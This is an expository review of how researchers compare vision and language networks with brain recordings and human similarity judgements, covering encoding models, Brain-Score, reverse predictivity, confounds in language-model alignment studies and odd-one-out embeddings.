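Neuroscientists usually compare vision networks with the brain by prediction rather than by tables of distances. They show the same pictures to a network and to a monkey or a person, and test how well a weighted sum of the network's activations predicts the response of each neuron or voxel. The fitted weighted sum is called an encoding model. For more than ten years, encoding models have supplied the main evidence that networks trained to recognise objects resemble the primate visual system. In newer studies, researchers also predict the network's activations from brain responses, and find a weaker resemblance.

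### How an encoding model works

Suppose an electrode records one neuron while a monkey looks at a series of pictures. Let yᵢ be the neuron's response to picture i, and xᵢ the activation state of one network layer for the same picture. Ridge regression, the usual method, finds the list of weights w that minimizes

Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖².

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes large weights, and λ sets how strongly. This penalty keeps a layer with many units from simply fitting the noise.

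As with other linear maps, the score comes from pictures not used in the fitting. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), for example, fitted the weights on 80% of the pictures and predicted the responses to the other 20%. It repeated this for ten random splits and took the median over recording sites.

The last step corrects for noise. Researchers split the repeated viewings of each picture into two halves, average the neuron's responses in each half, and correlate the two sets of averages. Suppose the correlation is 0.70. An average over all the viewings is less noisy than an average over half of them, and the Spearman-Brown formula puts its reliability at 2 × 0.70 / (1 + 0.70), or 0.82. Even a perfect model would then correlate with the recorded averages at √0.82, or about 0.91. If a network's predictions correlate with them at 0.64, the corrected correlation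 is 0.64/0.91, or 0.70. Squaring this gives the network's share of the explainable variance, which is the variance in the neuron's responses that isn't noise. Here the share is about half.

Only the weights w come from brain data. The network learned its features beforehand, typically from labelled photographs, so a high score means that this training produced features from which a simple formula can predict neural responses.

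### Early results

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues applied this method to recordings from the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of macaques. Among the networks they tested, those that recognised objects better also predicted the neurons' responses better, and their best network accounted for roughly half of the explainable variance. The finding suggested that engineers who built better object recognisers would also produce better models of the brain.

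The public benchmark Brain-Score turned this idea into a ranking. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes its original data. Monkeys held their gaze still while viewing 2,560 pictures for 100 milliseconds each. Each picture showed a single object pasted onto a random natural background. Electrodes recorded from 168 sites in IT and 88 in V4, an intermediate visual area, and the benchmark used the average response between 70 and 170 milliseconds. A network's overall score was the mean of its scores for predicting V4, predicting IT, matching people's choices, and matching the time at which IT settles on an object's category.

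Researchers then asked how much of the success was due to a network's design. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021), Katherine Storrs and colleagues compared nine designs with fMRI responses in the human counterpart of IT to 62 pictures of objects. They used representational similarity analysis and also reweighted each network's features to match the brain, testing the weights on new pictures and new people. Trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones. Reweighting improved the match by a further 124%, and after training and reweighting, all nine designs did about equally well. The large gain from reweighting implies that the networks had many of the features that human IT uses, but in the wrong proportions.

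In a conference abstract in the Vision Sciences Society's *Theory* (2025), Colin Conwell and Michael Bonner used the Natural Scenes Dataset to examine more than 1,200 networks. Networks with different designs, tasks and training pictures again tended to predict the brain about equally well. A signal-to-noise ratio best predicted the remaining differences, doing better than recognition accuracy. This ratio is roughly how far apart a network's states for different categories lie compared with the spread within each category. Conwell and Bonner suggest that this part of the brain may supply a set of features for recognising objects, while the recognition itself happens elsewhere.

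### The scores stop rising

Networks still typically explain about half of the variance in IT. According to the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault's *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (2026), brain scores have stayed near that level for ten years, while recognition accuracy has risen a great deal. Because the noise correction has already removed the random part of the responses, the unexplained half is reliable variation that the fitted networks fail to capture.

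The most accurate networks may be getting worse as brain models. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), Drew Linsley and colleagues found that more accurate networks no longer predicted IT better. They considered whether the networks' designs were too unlike the visual cortex or whether training led the networks to use features that animals don't. To test this, they used the neural harmonizer, which trains a network to rely on the parts of a picture that people find informative. The harmonized networks predicted IT better with the same designs, so the researchers attributed the problem much more to training routines and the choice of data than to design.

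Later studies also found a plateau, but they differ on whether the match then declines. Mineault cites a 2025 study by Linsley, Feng and Serre in which networks above about 70% accuracy explained less of the variance in high-level visual neurons and matched human judgements less closely. In another 2025 study, Gokce and Schrimpf found that more training data kept improving the match to behaviour, while the match to neurons levelled off. The method could cause part of a plateau. The noise ceiling doesn't allow for errors in the fitted weights, and a few thousand pictures are too few to estimate the weights of a very wide layer precisely, so a network with all the right features could still score below 100%. But this would not explain why harmonized networks of the same design do better.

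Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream’s execution*, found that networks without feedback predicted about half of the variance in the early part of the response, but less than 20% between 150 and 200 milliseconds after a picture appeared. For many of the difficult pictures, the population of neurons distinguished the object only in this later period. By then the brain's feedback connections have had time to act, and these networks have nothing equivalent.

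Most of the recordings also come from animals viewing images passively. Fide, Muzellec and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, recorded from two macaques while they passively viewed 1,320 pictures and while they had to tell objects apart in the same pictures. The 38 networks tested, all built for object recognition, predicted the neurons slightly worse during the task, though the researchers had expected them to do better. The drop was much larger between 170 and 200 milliseconds into the response than between 70 and 100. Yet the neural responses during the task predicted which pictures the animals got right better than the responses during passive viewing did. A benchmark built on passive viewing therefore leaves out some of the activity most relevant to behaviour.

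### Predicting the network from the brain

An encoding model is scored on how well a network's units predict the responses of neurons, and features that only the network has don't lower the score. For example, a network might have three units, which respond to animals, outdoor scenes and surface texture, while a brain area has two neurons, which respond to animals and outdoor scenes. The units predict both neurons perfectly, so the usual score is 100%. The neurons predict the first two units perfectly and the third not at all, so the average score in that direction is 67%.

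Muzellec and Kar (2025) made this second score into a standard test in *Reverse Predictivity*. The usual score, forward predictivity, measures how well a network's units predict the responses of neurons. Reverse predictivity uses the same kind of regression to predict each unit of the network from the recorded neurons. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study on 25 March 2026.

According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers' main set of 1,320 pictures showed ten kinds of object, such as bears, faces, cars and chairs, against natural, indoor or outdoor backgrounds. Another 300 pictures showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations. An early conference abstract on the project reports 288 recording sites in the IT of two macaques. The animals did 45 tasks, one for each pair of object kinds, and 80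 people provided behavioural data for comparison.

Networks that predicted the neurons well, explaining around 50% of the variance, often contained many units that the neurons could not predict. By contrast, each monkey's neurons predicted the other's about equally well. Muzellec and Kar conclude that the networks represent dimensions of the pictures that IT does not.

This result may partly reflect the different numbers of predictors used in the two directions. The forward regression can draw on thousands of units, while the reverse one has at most a few hundred neurons, a tiny sample of IT. Some of the unpredictable units might therefore depend on signals in IT cells that the electrodes missed. Symmetry between the monkeys does not by itself rule this out, since both samples were small. A better control is to use one monkey's recorded neurons to predict both another monkey's neurons and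 the network's units. If they predict the other monkey's neurons better, the small sample cannot be the whole explanation. Muzellec and Kar accordingly treat the score between monkeys as the biological upper bound in the documentation of their software on PyPI, a repository for Python code. Recordings from many more cells could still reduce the number of units that seem to have no counterpart in the brain.

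Muzellec and Kar call the network units that neurons predict well "common" and the others "unique". In the early version of their analysis, the best-predicted tenth of units matched the pattern of human and macaque successes and failures better than the worst-predicted tenth did. This held in four networks with quite different designs. Similarly, the IT neurons that another monkey's neurons predicted best also predicted human behaviour better. This suggests that the shared part of the code is what matters for recognising objects. Another possible explanation is that units with a strong, clean signal about the object are easier to predict from anything, including neurons and behaviour.

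Several ways of improving the forward score lower the reverse one. In a talk, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, Muzellec gave larger capacity and training for a single task as examples. She also said that networks trained on several behaviourally meaningful goals at once improved on both scores. Adversarial training improves the reverse score too, according to Mineault's account of the paper. Engineers repeatedly make small changes to the training pictures that are designed to fool the network, and train it to give the right answer anyway. The network then has to drop features that work on ordinary photographs but fail when the image changes slightly. Mineault suggests that ordinary networks, unlike the brain, pick up many of these brittle features because nothing prevents them from doing so.

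He uses the same idea to reconcile Muzellec and Kar's results with Chen and Bonner's finding that networks and brains share a small core of universal dimensions. The method that found the core gives most weight to directions with high variance. A network can share those with the brain and still have hundreds of private dimensions, each with too little variance to affect the result much. Reverse predictivity averages over units, and many private dimensions can lower that average.

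### Raising the reverse score

Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether the imbalance depends on how the variance of a network's states is spread across directions. They ranked the directions from most to least variance. In many systems, the variance of the i-th direction is roughly proportional to i^−α. The tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first if α is 1, but about a thirtieth if α is 1.5, so a larger α means that the states vary mostly along fewer directions. Kostousov and colleagues trained networks without labels, teaching them to match two altered versions of the same photograph, and added a penalty that pushed α in one layer towards a chosen value.

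They scored the networks on recordings from 168 sites in IT with 3,200 pictures. Without the penalty, the neurons explained 12% of the variance in the network's units. In the networks with the highest α, between 1.2 and 1.6, they explained 29%. The forward score fell. To weigh the two together, Kostousov and colleagues used a combined score from Muzellec and Kar,

2 × forward × reverse / (forward + reverse),

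which punishes imbalance. A network with scores of 50% and 12% gets 19%, although their ordinary average is 31%. The combined score rose from about 20% to 31%. Among the fifth of units that the neurons predicted best, the imbalance even changed sign in the networks with the highest α, with 45% for the reverse score and 37% for the forward one.

The experiment shows that the imbalance depends on training, but not that the altered networks are more like the brain. Their states had fewer effective dimensions, which makes them easier to predict from any limited set of neurons. Mineault reports that α is close to 1 in the primary visual cortex of mice and macaques, so the best reverse scores came from networks whose variance falls off more steeply than it does there, though IT may differ from the primary visual cortex. The two scores are most useful together, because a designer could raise the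 reverse score just by making a network discard information, and the forward score just by adding features.

### Why a good prediction may not mean a shared code

A high forward score has several possible explanations. One is that the regression can freely reweight the network's features. It can give a large weight to a feature that hardly matters inside the network, so the score depends on which features the network contains and very little on how it organises them. The large gain from reweighting in the study by Storrs and colleagues came from this freedom.

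Another is redundancy, since a layer with thousands of units can produce the same prediction in many ways. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* describes a direct test with three regions of human visual cortex that respond mainly to faces, bodies and places. Some network units also prefer one of these categories, but they were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the matching regions. The researchers showed this by fitting encoding models without any of those units, then with only those units. Successfully predicting the face region therefore doesn't imply that the network has anything like a face region.

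The psychologists Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers stress a third explanation, that properties of natural pictures tend to occur together. Zebras, for example, have both a typical shape and stripes. A neuron that responds to the shape and a network unit that responds to stripes will both be active for nearly every photograph of a zebra, so one predicts the other although they respond to different things. Testing on new photographs does not reveal the difference, because the shape and stripes occur together in those too. Bowers et al. complain that the field's loose standards for judging such correspondences, along with marketing hype, have led to many unjustified claims.

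*Monkey See, Model Knew* (Conwell et al., 2024) compared vision networks with language models that processed only text, using 1,000 captioned pictures. The language models predicted activity in the visual cortex of four people and six macaques, with a markedly similar pattern in both species. Macaques have no language, so the models' predictive success cannot mean that the recorded neurons encode anything linguistic. Conwell and colleagues conclude that the statistics of language reflect the statistics of the visual world. Captions that mention a beach, for example, tend to go with a certain kind of picture, which is enough to predict some of the activity.

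Such correlations can weaken when researchers test models on pictures that differ systematically from those used for fitting. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models* (2024), Madan, Xiao and colleagues assembled IT responses from seven monkeys to 8,233 natural pictures, with more than 300,000 presentations. They fitted encoding models on pictures from one range of a property such as contrast or hue, then tested them on pictures outside that range. In the worst cases, the models kept only about 20% of their usual performance. If a network and IT shared a code for objects, a change of colour should not matter so much. But part of the drop may come from the fitted weights, since the regression used no pictures from the new range. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual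 Cortex* (2026) reports that networks that predict ordinary recordings equally well can also differ sharply when researchers use them to design pictures that should drive a neuron to a chosen firing rate.

### Stricter standards

If encoding models are too permissive, researchers need a principled way to decide which maps from network activity to neural responses to allow. They disagree even about whether the maps should be more or less flexible. *Quantifying the Brain Predictivity of Artificial Neural Networks With Nonlinear Response Mapping* argues that nothing justifies assuming a linear relation between network layers and neurons, and recommends a nonlinear map. This can raise prediction scores, but a sufficiently flexible map does the brain's computation itself and would make almost any network look like a good model.

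*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) uses comparisons between animals to decide how flexible the map between a network and a brain should be. No two brains match neuron for neuron, so comparing even two members of the same species requires a map. The paper proposes finding the most restrictive class of maps that still accurately predicts one animal's responses from another's, and using only that class to compare a network with a brain. The network and the brain should then predict each other's responses as well as two members of the species do. The researchers identified such classes for a population of simulated networks, for mice and for people. The maps were strict enough to distinguish different brain areas, yet they predicted neural activity accurately. This counters a common view that researchers must choose between good prediction and finding the right mechanism.

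Under this standard, the evidence favoured topographic networks as models of the visual system. The units in these networks have positions on a simulated sheet, and training encourages neighbouring units to respond similarly, as neighbouring cells in the cortex do. Mayukh Deb and colleagues separately found that such training also lowers the dimensionality of a network's states and improves its predictions of neural data. Lower dimensionality can therefore accompany a better forward score, unlike in the networks of Kostousov and colleagues.

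A machine passes Alan Turing's original test if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. The NeuroAI Turing Test, which Jenelle Feather and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead requires a network's behaviour and internal states to be as close to an animal's as animals' are to one another. Suppose the accepted maps capture 80% of the explainable variance when predicting one monkey's neurons from another's. A network that reaches 50% then fails, even if it outperforms every other network. If the figure between monkeys is also 50%, the same network passes. The test is easiest where animals differ most or where recordings sample their brains poorly, so a pass on a small dataset is weak evidence that a network resembles the brain.

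Network activations reliably follow the order of the visual areas, with early layers matching early areas and later layers matching later ones, according to *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026). A stricter test would consider how well a layer predicts each of several areas. Suppose V4 in one monkey predicts 70% of the variance in another monkey's V4, 50% in its IT and 40% in its primary visual cortex. A layer proposed as a model of V4 should produce roughly the same three numbers. A layer that predicted 70% in all three areas would score well on an ordinary benchmark, but it would resemble a large store of general-purpose features more than it resembled V4.

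### Prediction and explanation

On 11 November 2026 *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Mineault and Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington on whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body. They scheduled a second round for four days later, at the annual meeting of the Society for Neuroscience. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in large networks trained directly on brain recordings, and that Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among those that released or began building such models in 2026.

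Mineault argues that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis does not hold exactly for brains. If it did, neuroscientists could simply wait for better networks to converge on the brain's code. He expects capable networks and brains to converge by default, which makes the places where they diverge "a central object of study". On this view, failed predictions are useful too, because they could reveal constraints peculiar to the brain and perhaps the source of its robustness.

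Neuroscience has traditionally looked for causes, whereas machine learning has aimed at prediction. The Transmitter's *Trading places* cites Brain-Score as a sign that neuroscience is moving towards prediction. The objection to relying on prediction is that it can succeed without identifying causes. A network could predict a neuron's firing from features that play no part in producing it, just as a table of past tides can predict tomorrow's high tide without any mention of the moon. Kohitij Kar, Muzellec's co-author, argues that networks that fail the reverse test are poor hypotheses about the brain, even if they do well on the forward test.

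Animals move their eyes, heads and limbs, and so help determine what they see next. Experimenters deliberately remove this from standard recordings by fixing the animal's gaze and showing each picture for a tenth of a second. A network could match every response under those conditions and still miss how vision guides movement. Leaving the body out is reasonable when studying only the first moments of object recognition, but it is harder to justify for the late and task-dependent responses that current networks predict worst.

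The 2014 results were interesting because the networks had not been fitted to neural data before the final regression. Their success was therefore evidence that learning to recognise objects leads to features like the brain's. Networks trained directly on brain recordings will probably predict new responses better, perhaps much better, but that would not show that a system trained on anything else would arrive at the same code.

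## Predicting the brain's response to language

Researchers also use encoding models to compare language models with the brain, using written or spoken texts instead of pictures. Unlike a picture, a sentence arrives word by word, so researchers have to decide which of the network's states to match with each moment of the recording. With fMRI the match is rough, because the blood response lags by several seconds, during which a speaker says ten or more words. For stories heard in the scanner, one method pairs each scan with the network's state for the word spoken about four seconds earlier. For written sentences, researchers often add up or average the states for all the words.

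Language networks' training also resembles human experience less than vision networks' training does. Most language networks learned only to predict missing or upcoming words, without sounds, sights or anyone to talk to. If their states still predict brain activity, learning to predict words might be enough to produce something like the human code for language.

### A perfect score and its causes

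In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested how well 43 language models predicted three sets of brain recordings. The best was GPT2-XL, a 48-layer network that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word. It accounted for 100% of the explainable variance in fMRI data from people reading short passages. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain may also be optimizing for next-word prediction. Untrained networks with random weights also did surprisingly well, which led to speculation that the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, is somewhat brain-like even before training.

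Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same recordings and traced much of the success to the way the data were split. Each passage had three or four sentences, shown eight seconds apart. Schrimpf and colleagues had shuffled the sentences before dividing them into training and test sets, so the regression might be trained on sentences 1, 2 and 4 of a passage and tested on sentence 3. But brain signals change slowly, so the response to sentence 3 resembles those to sentences 2 and 4 simply because it came between them. The regression can exploit this resemblance if its input features indicate which sentences belong to the same passage. A language model's states provide this information because they are similar for sentences on the same topic.

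To measure the effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that contains no language. It gives each sentence a list of numbers that overlaps only with the lists of neighbouring sentences in the same passage. On the shuffled data, this model predicted brain responses better than GPT2-XL did, and it accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other. When they instead put each whole passage in either the fitting or the testing data, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers nearly reversed, with the middle layers going from worst to best. With this split, GPT2-XL did no better than chance on the third dataset, in which people listened to stories.

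Random networks predicted the passage data because their states encode how long a sentence is and where it comes in its passage. They encode length because a processing step inside the network gives every word's state a slightly positive average, so the sum over a sentence grows with the number of words. Length and position together accounted for at least 98% of what the random networks explained.

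Feghhi and colleagues then asked how much of the trained network's success simple features could account for. If R² is the share of variance that a model explains in new data, the covered share is

1 − (R² of both together − R² of simple features) / R² of network.

Suppose the network alone explains 3.0% of the variance, the simple features alone explain 2.5%, and both together explain 3.1%. Adding the network to the simple features explains only another 0.6 percentage points, so the simple features account for 80% of the variance that the network explains alone. The table gives the results for the two passage experiments as features were added. A static word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word's meaning and stays the same in every context.

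| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| … and static word embeddings | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| … and the sense of each word in context | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| … and sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

A later paper from the same group, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains can emerge from non-robust methods*, tested more models. When whole passages were kept together and a standard regression was used, next-word predictors no longer beat other kinds of language models, and models that were better at predicting the next word no longer reliably fit the brain better. Position and word rate (the number of words a person takes in per unit of time) predicted brain responses as well as GPT2-XL did on two of the three datasets.

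Calling position a confound may go too far. In the second of the three datasets, electrodes on the brain's surface recorded activity that changed over the course of each sentence, probably as readers put its meaning together, which would be part of language processing. But a feature that encodes only a word's place in the sentence accounted for 82% of what GPT2-XL explained there, so the fit is little evidence that the network puts meaning together in the same way. The datasets are also small, with between five and fifteen people each. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that complex features might have a much larger advantage in datasets with many hours of recordings per person.

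*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) defends the correlations against a different worry, that regressions on very large tables find patterns by chance. Compressing the brain data from about 200,000 dimensions to 50 left the scores of intact networks largely unchanged. Networks of similar design trained on protein sequences scored at most 0.03, compared with 0.23 for the worst language model. Brain responses and the best-scoring network were also strongly similar under CKA and under a measure that computes the best match between two tables of distances without using information about which items correspond.

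These checks do not remove the confounds that Feghhi and colleagues found. Parra used 243 sentences from the same passage data and does not report whether sentences from one passage were kept together. Slow drift would survive compression because it is a broad pattern, not an artifact of having many dimensions. It would also raise CKA, which compares all pairs of sentences, including those close together in time. A protein network has no information about which sentences share a topic, so it should score badly whether the language models succeed through meaning or through drift. Removing the networks' information about word order lowered their scores by up to 0.4, but this result is also ambiguous, because in next-word predictors it also removes information about sentence length, which the average of a sentence's position codes reveals.

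### Size and training

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis suggests that larger and more capable language models should fit the brain better. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies and concluded that the evidence supports this, but the studies they describe disagree. Antonello and colleagues found that the fit rises with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling adds about the same amount. When Lin and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones of the same width, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Wider layers give the regression more predictors, whatever the network has learned. Hosseini and colleagues found that a network trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, already fitted the brain almost as well as networks trained on billions. Further training improved its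 word prediction but not its fit to the brain.

Tracking one network through its training avoids the problem of width. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) did this and found that the fit to the brain rose first, then the network's command of grammar, and only later its ability to use language for things like reasoning. The fit can therefore improve before the network develops the abilities that make language models useful, which is consistent with the fit depending heavily on word meanings and simple regularities.

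*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) found a measure that follows grammar more closely. In most people, language depends more on the left half of the brain than on the right. After about 10 billion words and word pieces of training, a network's predictions suddenly became more accurate for the left half than for the right, just as it mastered grammar. Its progress in arithmetic did not follow the same pattern. Drift and word rate should affect both halves about equally, so they are unlikely to explain a difference that appears at that point. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), networks trained to predict brain activity badly also got worse at linguistic tasks, which is further evidence that the fit is more than an artefact.

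Model size may matter more outside ordinary reading and listening. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) used scans of 170 people thinking up unusual uses for everyday objects. It tested models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, comparing distances instead of fitting a regression. Larger models matched better in the default mode network, a set of areas active when people come up with ideas, but not in the frontoparietal network, which is also involved in creative tasks.

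### Layers and the time course of comprehension

Electrodes on the brain's surface record fast enough to show whether the brain goes through a network's stages in the same order. For *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity in nine epilepsy patients as they listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. They fitted a separate regression for each pairing of an electrode with a layer of GPT2-XL, at each of 161 moments from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after. They then noted when each layer best predicted the brain activity.

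In the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, later layers predicted brain activity best at later times, with a correlation of 0.85 between layer number and peak time. The correlation was 0.93 in the temporal pole, where the first layer predicted activity best about 100 milliseconds before the word began and the last layer about 400 milliseconds after. There was no such order near the auditory cortex. These figures are for words that GPT2-XL predicted correctly, but the pattern also held for words it got wrong and for a newer network, Llama 2. Hand-built features for sounds, word parts, grammar and meaning did not reproduce this pattern.

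A less interesting explanation is that early layers describe the previous word and late layers the current one, with mixtures in between. The peaks would then shift simply because one word follows another. Goldstein and colleagues tested this by replacing the middle layers with straight-line blends of the first and last. The real layers followed the brain's timing significantly better than the blends. This rules out an even blend, but the layers could still shift from the previous word to the current one less evenly. The correlations also look more precise than they are, because neighbouring layers have similar states, so the 48 points are far from independent.

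GPT2-XL and the brain process language in a similar order but by different mechanisms. GPT2-XL passes each word through 48 layers, whereas the brain's sequence unfolds over time within a single area. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that networks that feed their output back into themselves may be closer to how the cortex works.

### Who did what to whom

Most recordings come from ordinary texts, in which sentences with different meanings also have different words. A network could match the brain on such texts by tracking words alone. *When word order matters* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2025; revised version published in *eLife*, May 2026) used sentences written to separate meaning from wording. The researchers began with six sentences, such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director", and made 18 versions of each. Some versions added details or replaced a word. Others kept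 the same words but swapped their roles, so that the director brought the cameraman to the equipment. Thirty people read all 108 sentences four times each in a high-resolution scanner.

Fodor and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to compare the brain responses with four kinds of model. The simplest averages the static embeddings of a sentence's words, so it represents the two sentences about the cameraman identically. The second is a group of five transformers. The third represents each sentence as a graph of who did what and counts the links that two graphs share. The fourth, a hybrid, sorts the words by role and compares agent with agent, verb with verb and so on.

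Across all 5,778 pairs of sentences, every model correlated positively with the brain's language areas, and the transformers were indistinguishable from the plain average of words. The differences appeared in the 918 pairs that came from the same original sentence. For these pairs, the table gives the models' correlations with the brain's language areas and with similarity ratings from 502 other people.

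| Model | Brain's language areas | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word embeddings | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Hybrid | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The word average correlated negatively with the brain responses because it represents sentences with swapped roles as nearly the same, while the brain responses to those sentences differed more than the responses to many pairs with different words. Transformers also represented sentences with swapped roles as too similar, but to a lesser degree. The two models with explicit roles had the highest correlations with the brain, though these were still small.

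The transformers have information about roles. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of the sentences, its answers correlated with the human ratings at 0.838, better than any of the four models. The hybrid also relied on GPT-4 to sort the words by role. But the sentence states that the researchers extracted differ from the brain in their geometry, because their similarity depends too much on shared words and too little on roles. An encoding model could correct this by giving the role information more weight, which may be one reason regression studies find a better match. Word content also dominated in Scott Fairhall's fMRI study of 64 people, in which embeddings of whole sentences captured brain responses only 20–25% better than embeddings of the same words in scrambled order.

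The weakest point of the study by Fodor and colleagues is that the human ratings barely correlated with the brain responses. The raters compared sentences side by side, while the people in the scanner read them one at a time, so the two groups may have attended to different things. Even so, the low correlation means that the scans don't simply measure meaning as people judge it. The graph model's match was also highest in the visual cortex, which suggests that the look of the sentences contributed to the match. The ranking of the four models stayed the same, though, after the researchers corrected for similarity in the visual cortex.

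### Predicting vision from text

Language models can predict brain activity even when people are not reading or listening to language. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, used scans of eight people looking at 906 photographs and gave captions of the photographs to language models trained only on text. In brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places, the best of the models' internal states predicted activity only slightly less well than vision networks that processed the photographs. Longer, more detailed captions written by AI gave better predictions than the short human captions used in earlier studies. Models trained to compare the meanings of texts predicted activity better than models trained to predict the next word.

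The text models receive no pixels, only a description of the photograph from a person or another network, so their success can't depend on processing an image as the visual cortex does. Information about what a picture shows is enough for much of the prediction, however the system obtains it. This weakens the common argument that vision networks predict activity in these areas because they learned to solve the same visual problem.

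Some researchers concluded instead that language has shaped the human visual system. The macaque results of Conwell et al. count against this, because text models predict the visual cortex of an animal without language in much the same way.

Language could still influence human vision despite the monkey results. Showing that it does would require a difference between the species, such as brain responses that text models predict in people but not in macaques looking at the same pictures.

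## Codes recovered from human similarity judgements

A table of distances between objects shows which ones a person treats as alike, but not which properties make them alike. Psychologists can recover candidate properties from the odd-one-out task, in which people see three objects from the THINGS collection and pick the one least like the other two. Researchers can also get choices from a network, either by asking it a question or by calculating them from its activations. Using the same method to recover properties from both sets of choices lets researchers compare people and networks one property at a time.

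### From choices to dimensions

Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, introduced the usual method. It gives each object a list of numbers, called an embedding, in which each number measures how strongly the object has some property. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists, the sum of the products dimension by dimension. The chance that people put objects i and j together, leaving k as the odd one out, is

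P(i, j) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)].

Suppose there are three dimensions, for food, redness and vehicles. A strawberry has the values (1.5, 1, 0), a banana (1.5, 0, 0) and a fire engine (0, 1, 1.5).

| Pair | Dot product | Exponential | Chance of being the chosen pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry–banana | 2.25 | 9.49 | 71.8% |
| Strawberry–fire engine | 1 | 2.72 | 20.6% |
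| Banana–fire engine | 0 | 1 | 7.6% |

Among the strawberry, the banana and the fire engine, the fire engine is the most likely odd one out. If a pillow with zeros on all three dimensions replaces the banana, the chance of pairing the strawberry with the fire engine rises to 57.6%. Their similarity is still 1, but both pairs that include the pillow have a similarity of 0.

In practice nobody knows the values or the properties in advance. A program starts with random numbers and adjusts them to minimize

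−Σ log P(pair that people chose) + λ Σ x,

where the second sum runs over every number in the embedding, and none may fall below zero. The first term rewards good predictions. The second penalizes every number above zero, which pushes most of them to zero.

Without these two constraints, the dimensions would be arbitrary, because rotating all the lists together leaves every dot product unchanged. Rotating by 45 degrees moves an object at (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), which raises its penalty from 1 to 1.41. It moves an object at (0, 1) to (−0.71, 0.71), which the method forbids because one value is negative. The fit therefore produces axes on which most objects have a value of zero. The method assumes that people characterize an object by the presence of a few properties.

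### The human dimensions

Zheng and colleagues obtained 49 dimensions from 1.45 million judgements. The median object had values above zero on 14 of them. Eleven more runs from different random starting points gave 47 to 50 dimensions, and on average about 39 of these had a close counterpart (a correlation of at least 0.8) in any other run. Most dimensions were therefore stable, but around ten depended on the starting point.

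The embedding predicted 63.7% of new choices, against a ceiling of 67.3%, while the best embedding derived from text alone predicted 49.3%. It also sorted objects into 23 categories with 84.6% accuracy, but a text embedding did equally well on this task.

Hebart and colleagues later fitted the full set of 4.70 million judgements and obtained 66 dimensions. Some are kinds of thing, such as animals, food and weapons. Others concern appearance, such as red, tubular and spherical, or qualities such as valuable and disgusting. People supply these names after the fit by looking at the objects with the highest values on each dimension. The commentary *How the mind sees the world* reports that, for the 49-dimension version, only six to eleven dimensions per object were needed to reach 95–99% of the full model's performance.

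### Putting the task to language models

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave two commercial models the same 4.7 million triplets. ChatGPT-3.5 could not process pictures, so it received each object's name and a short definition. Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025.

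| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own new choices that the embedding predicted | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Best possible prediction | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects sorted correctly into 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions (of 66) correlated above 0.4 with a human one | 31 | 42 | – |

All three embeddings have 66 dimensions because Du and colleagues kept that number to match the human embedding, after finding that predictions for all three levelled off at about 60. The shared number is therefore not a discovery about the models. The threshold for a match is also lenient, since two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16% of their variance.

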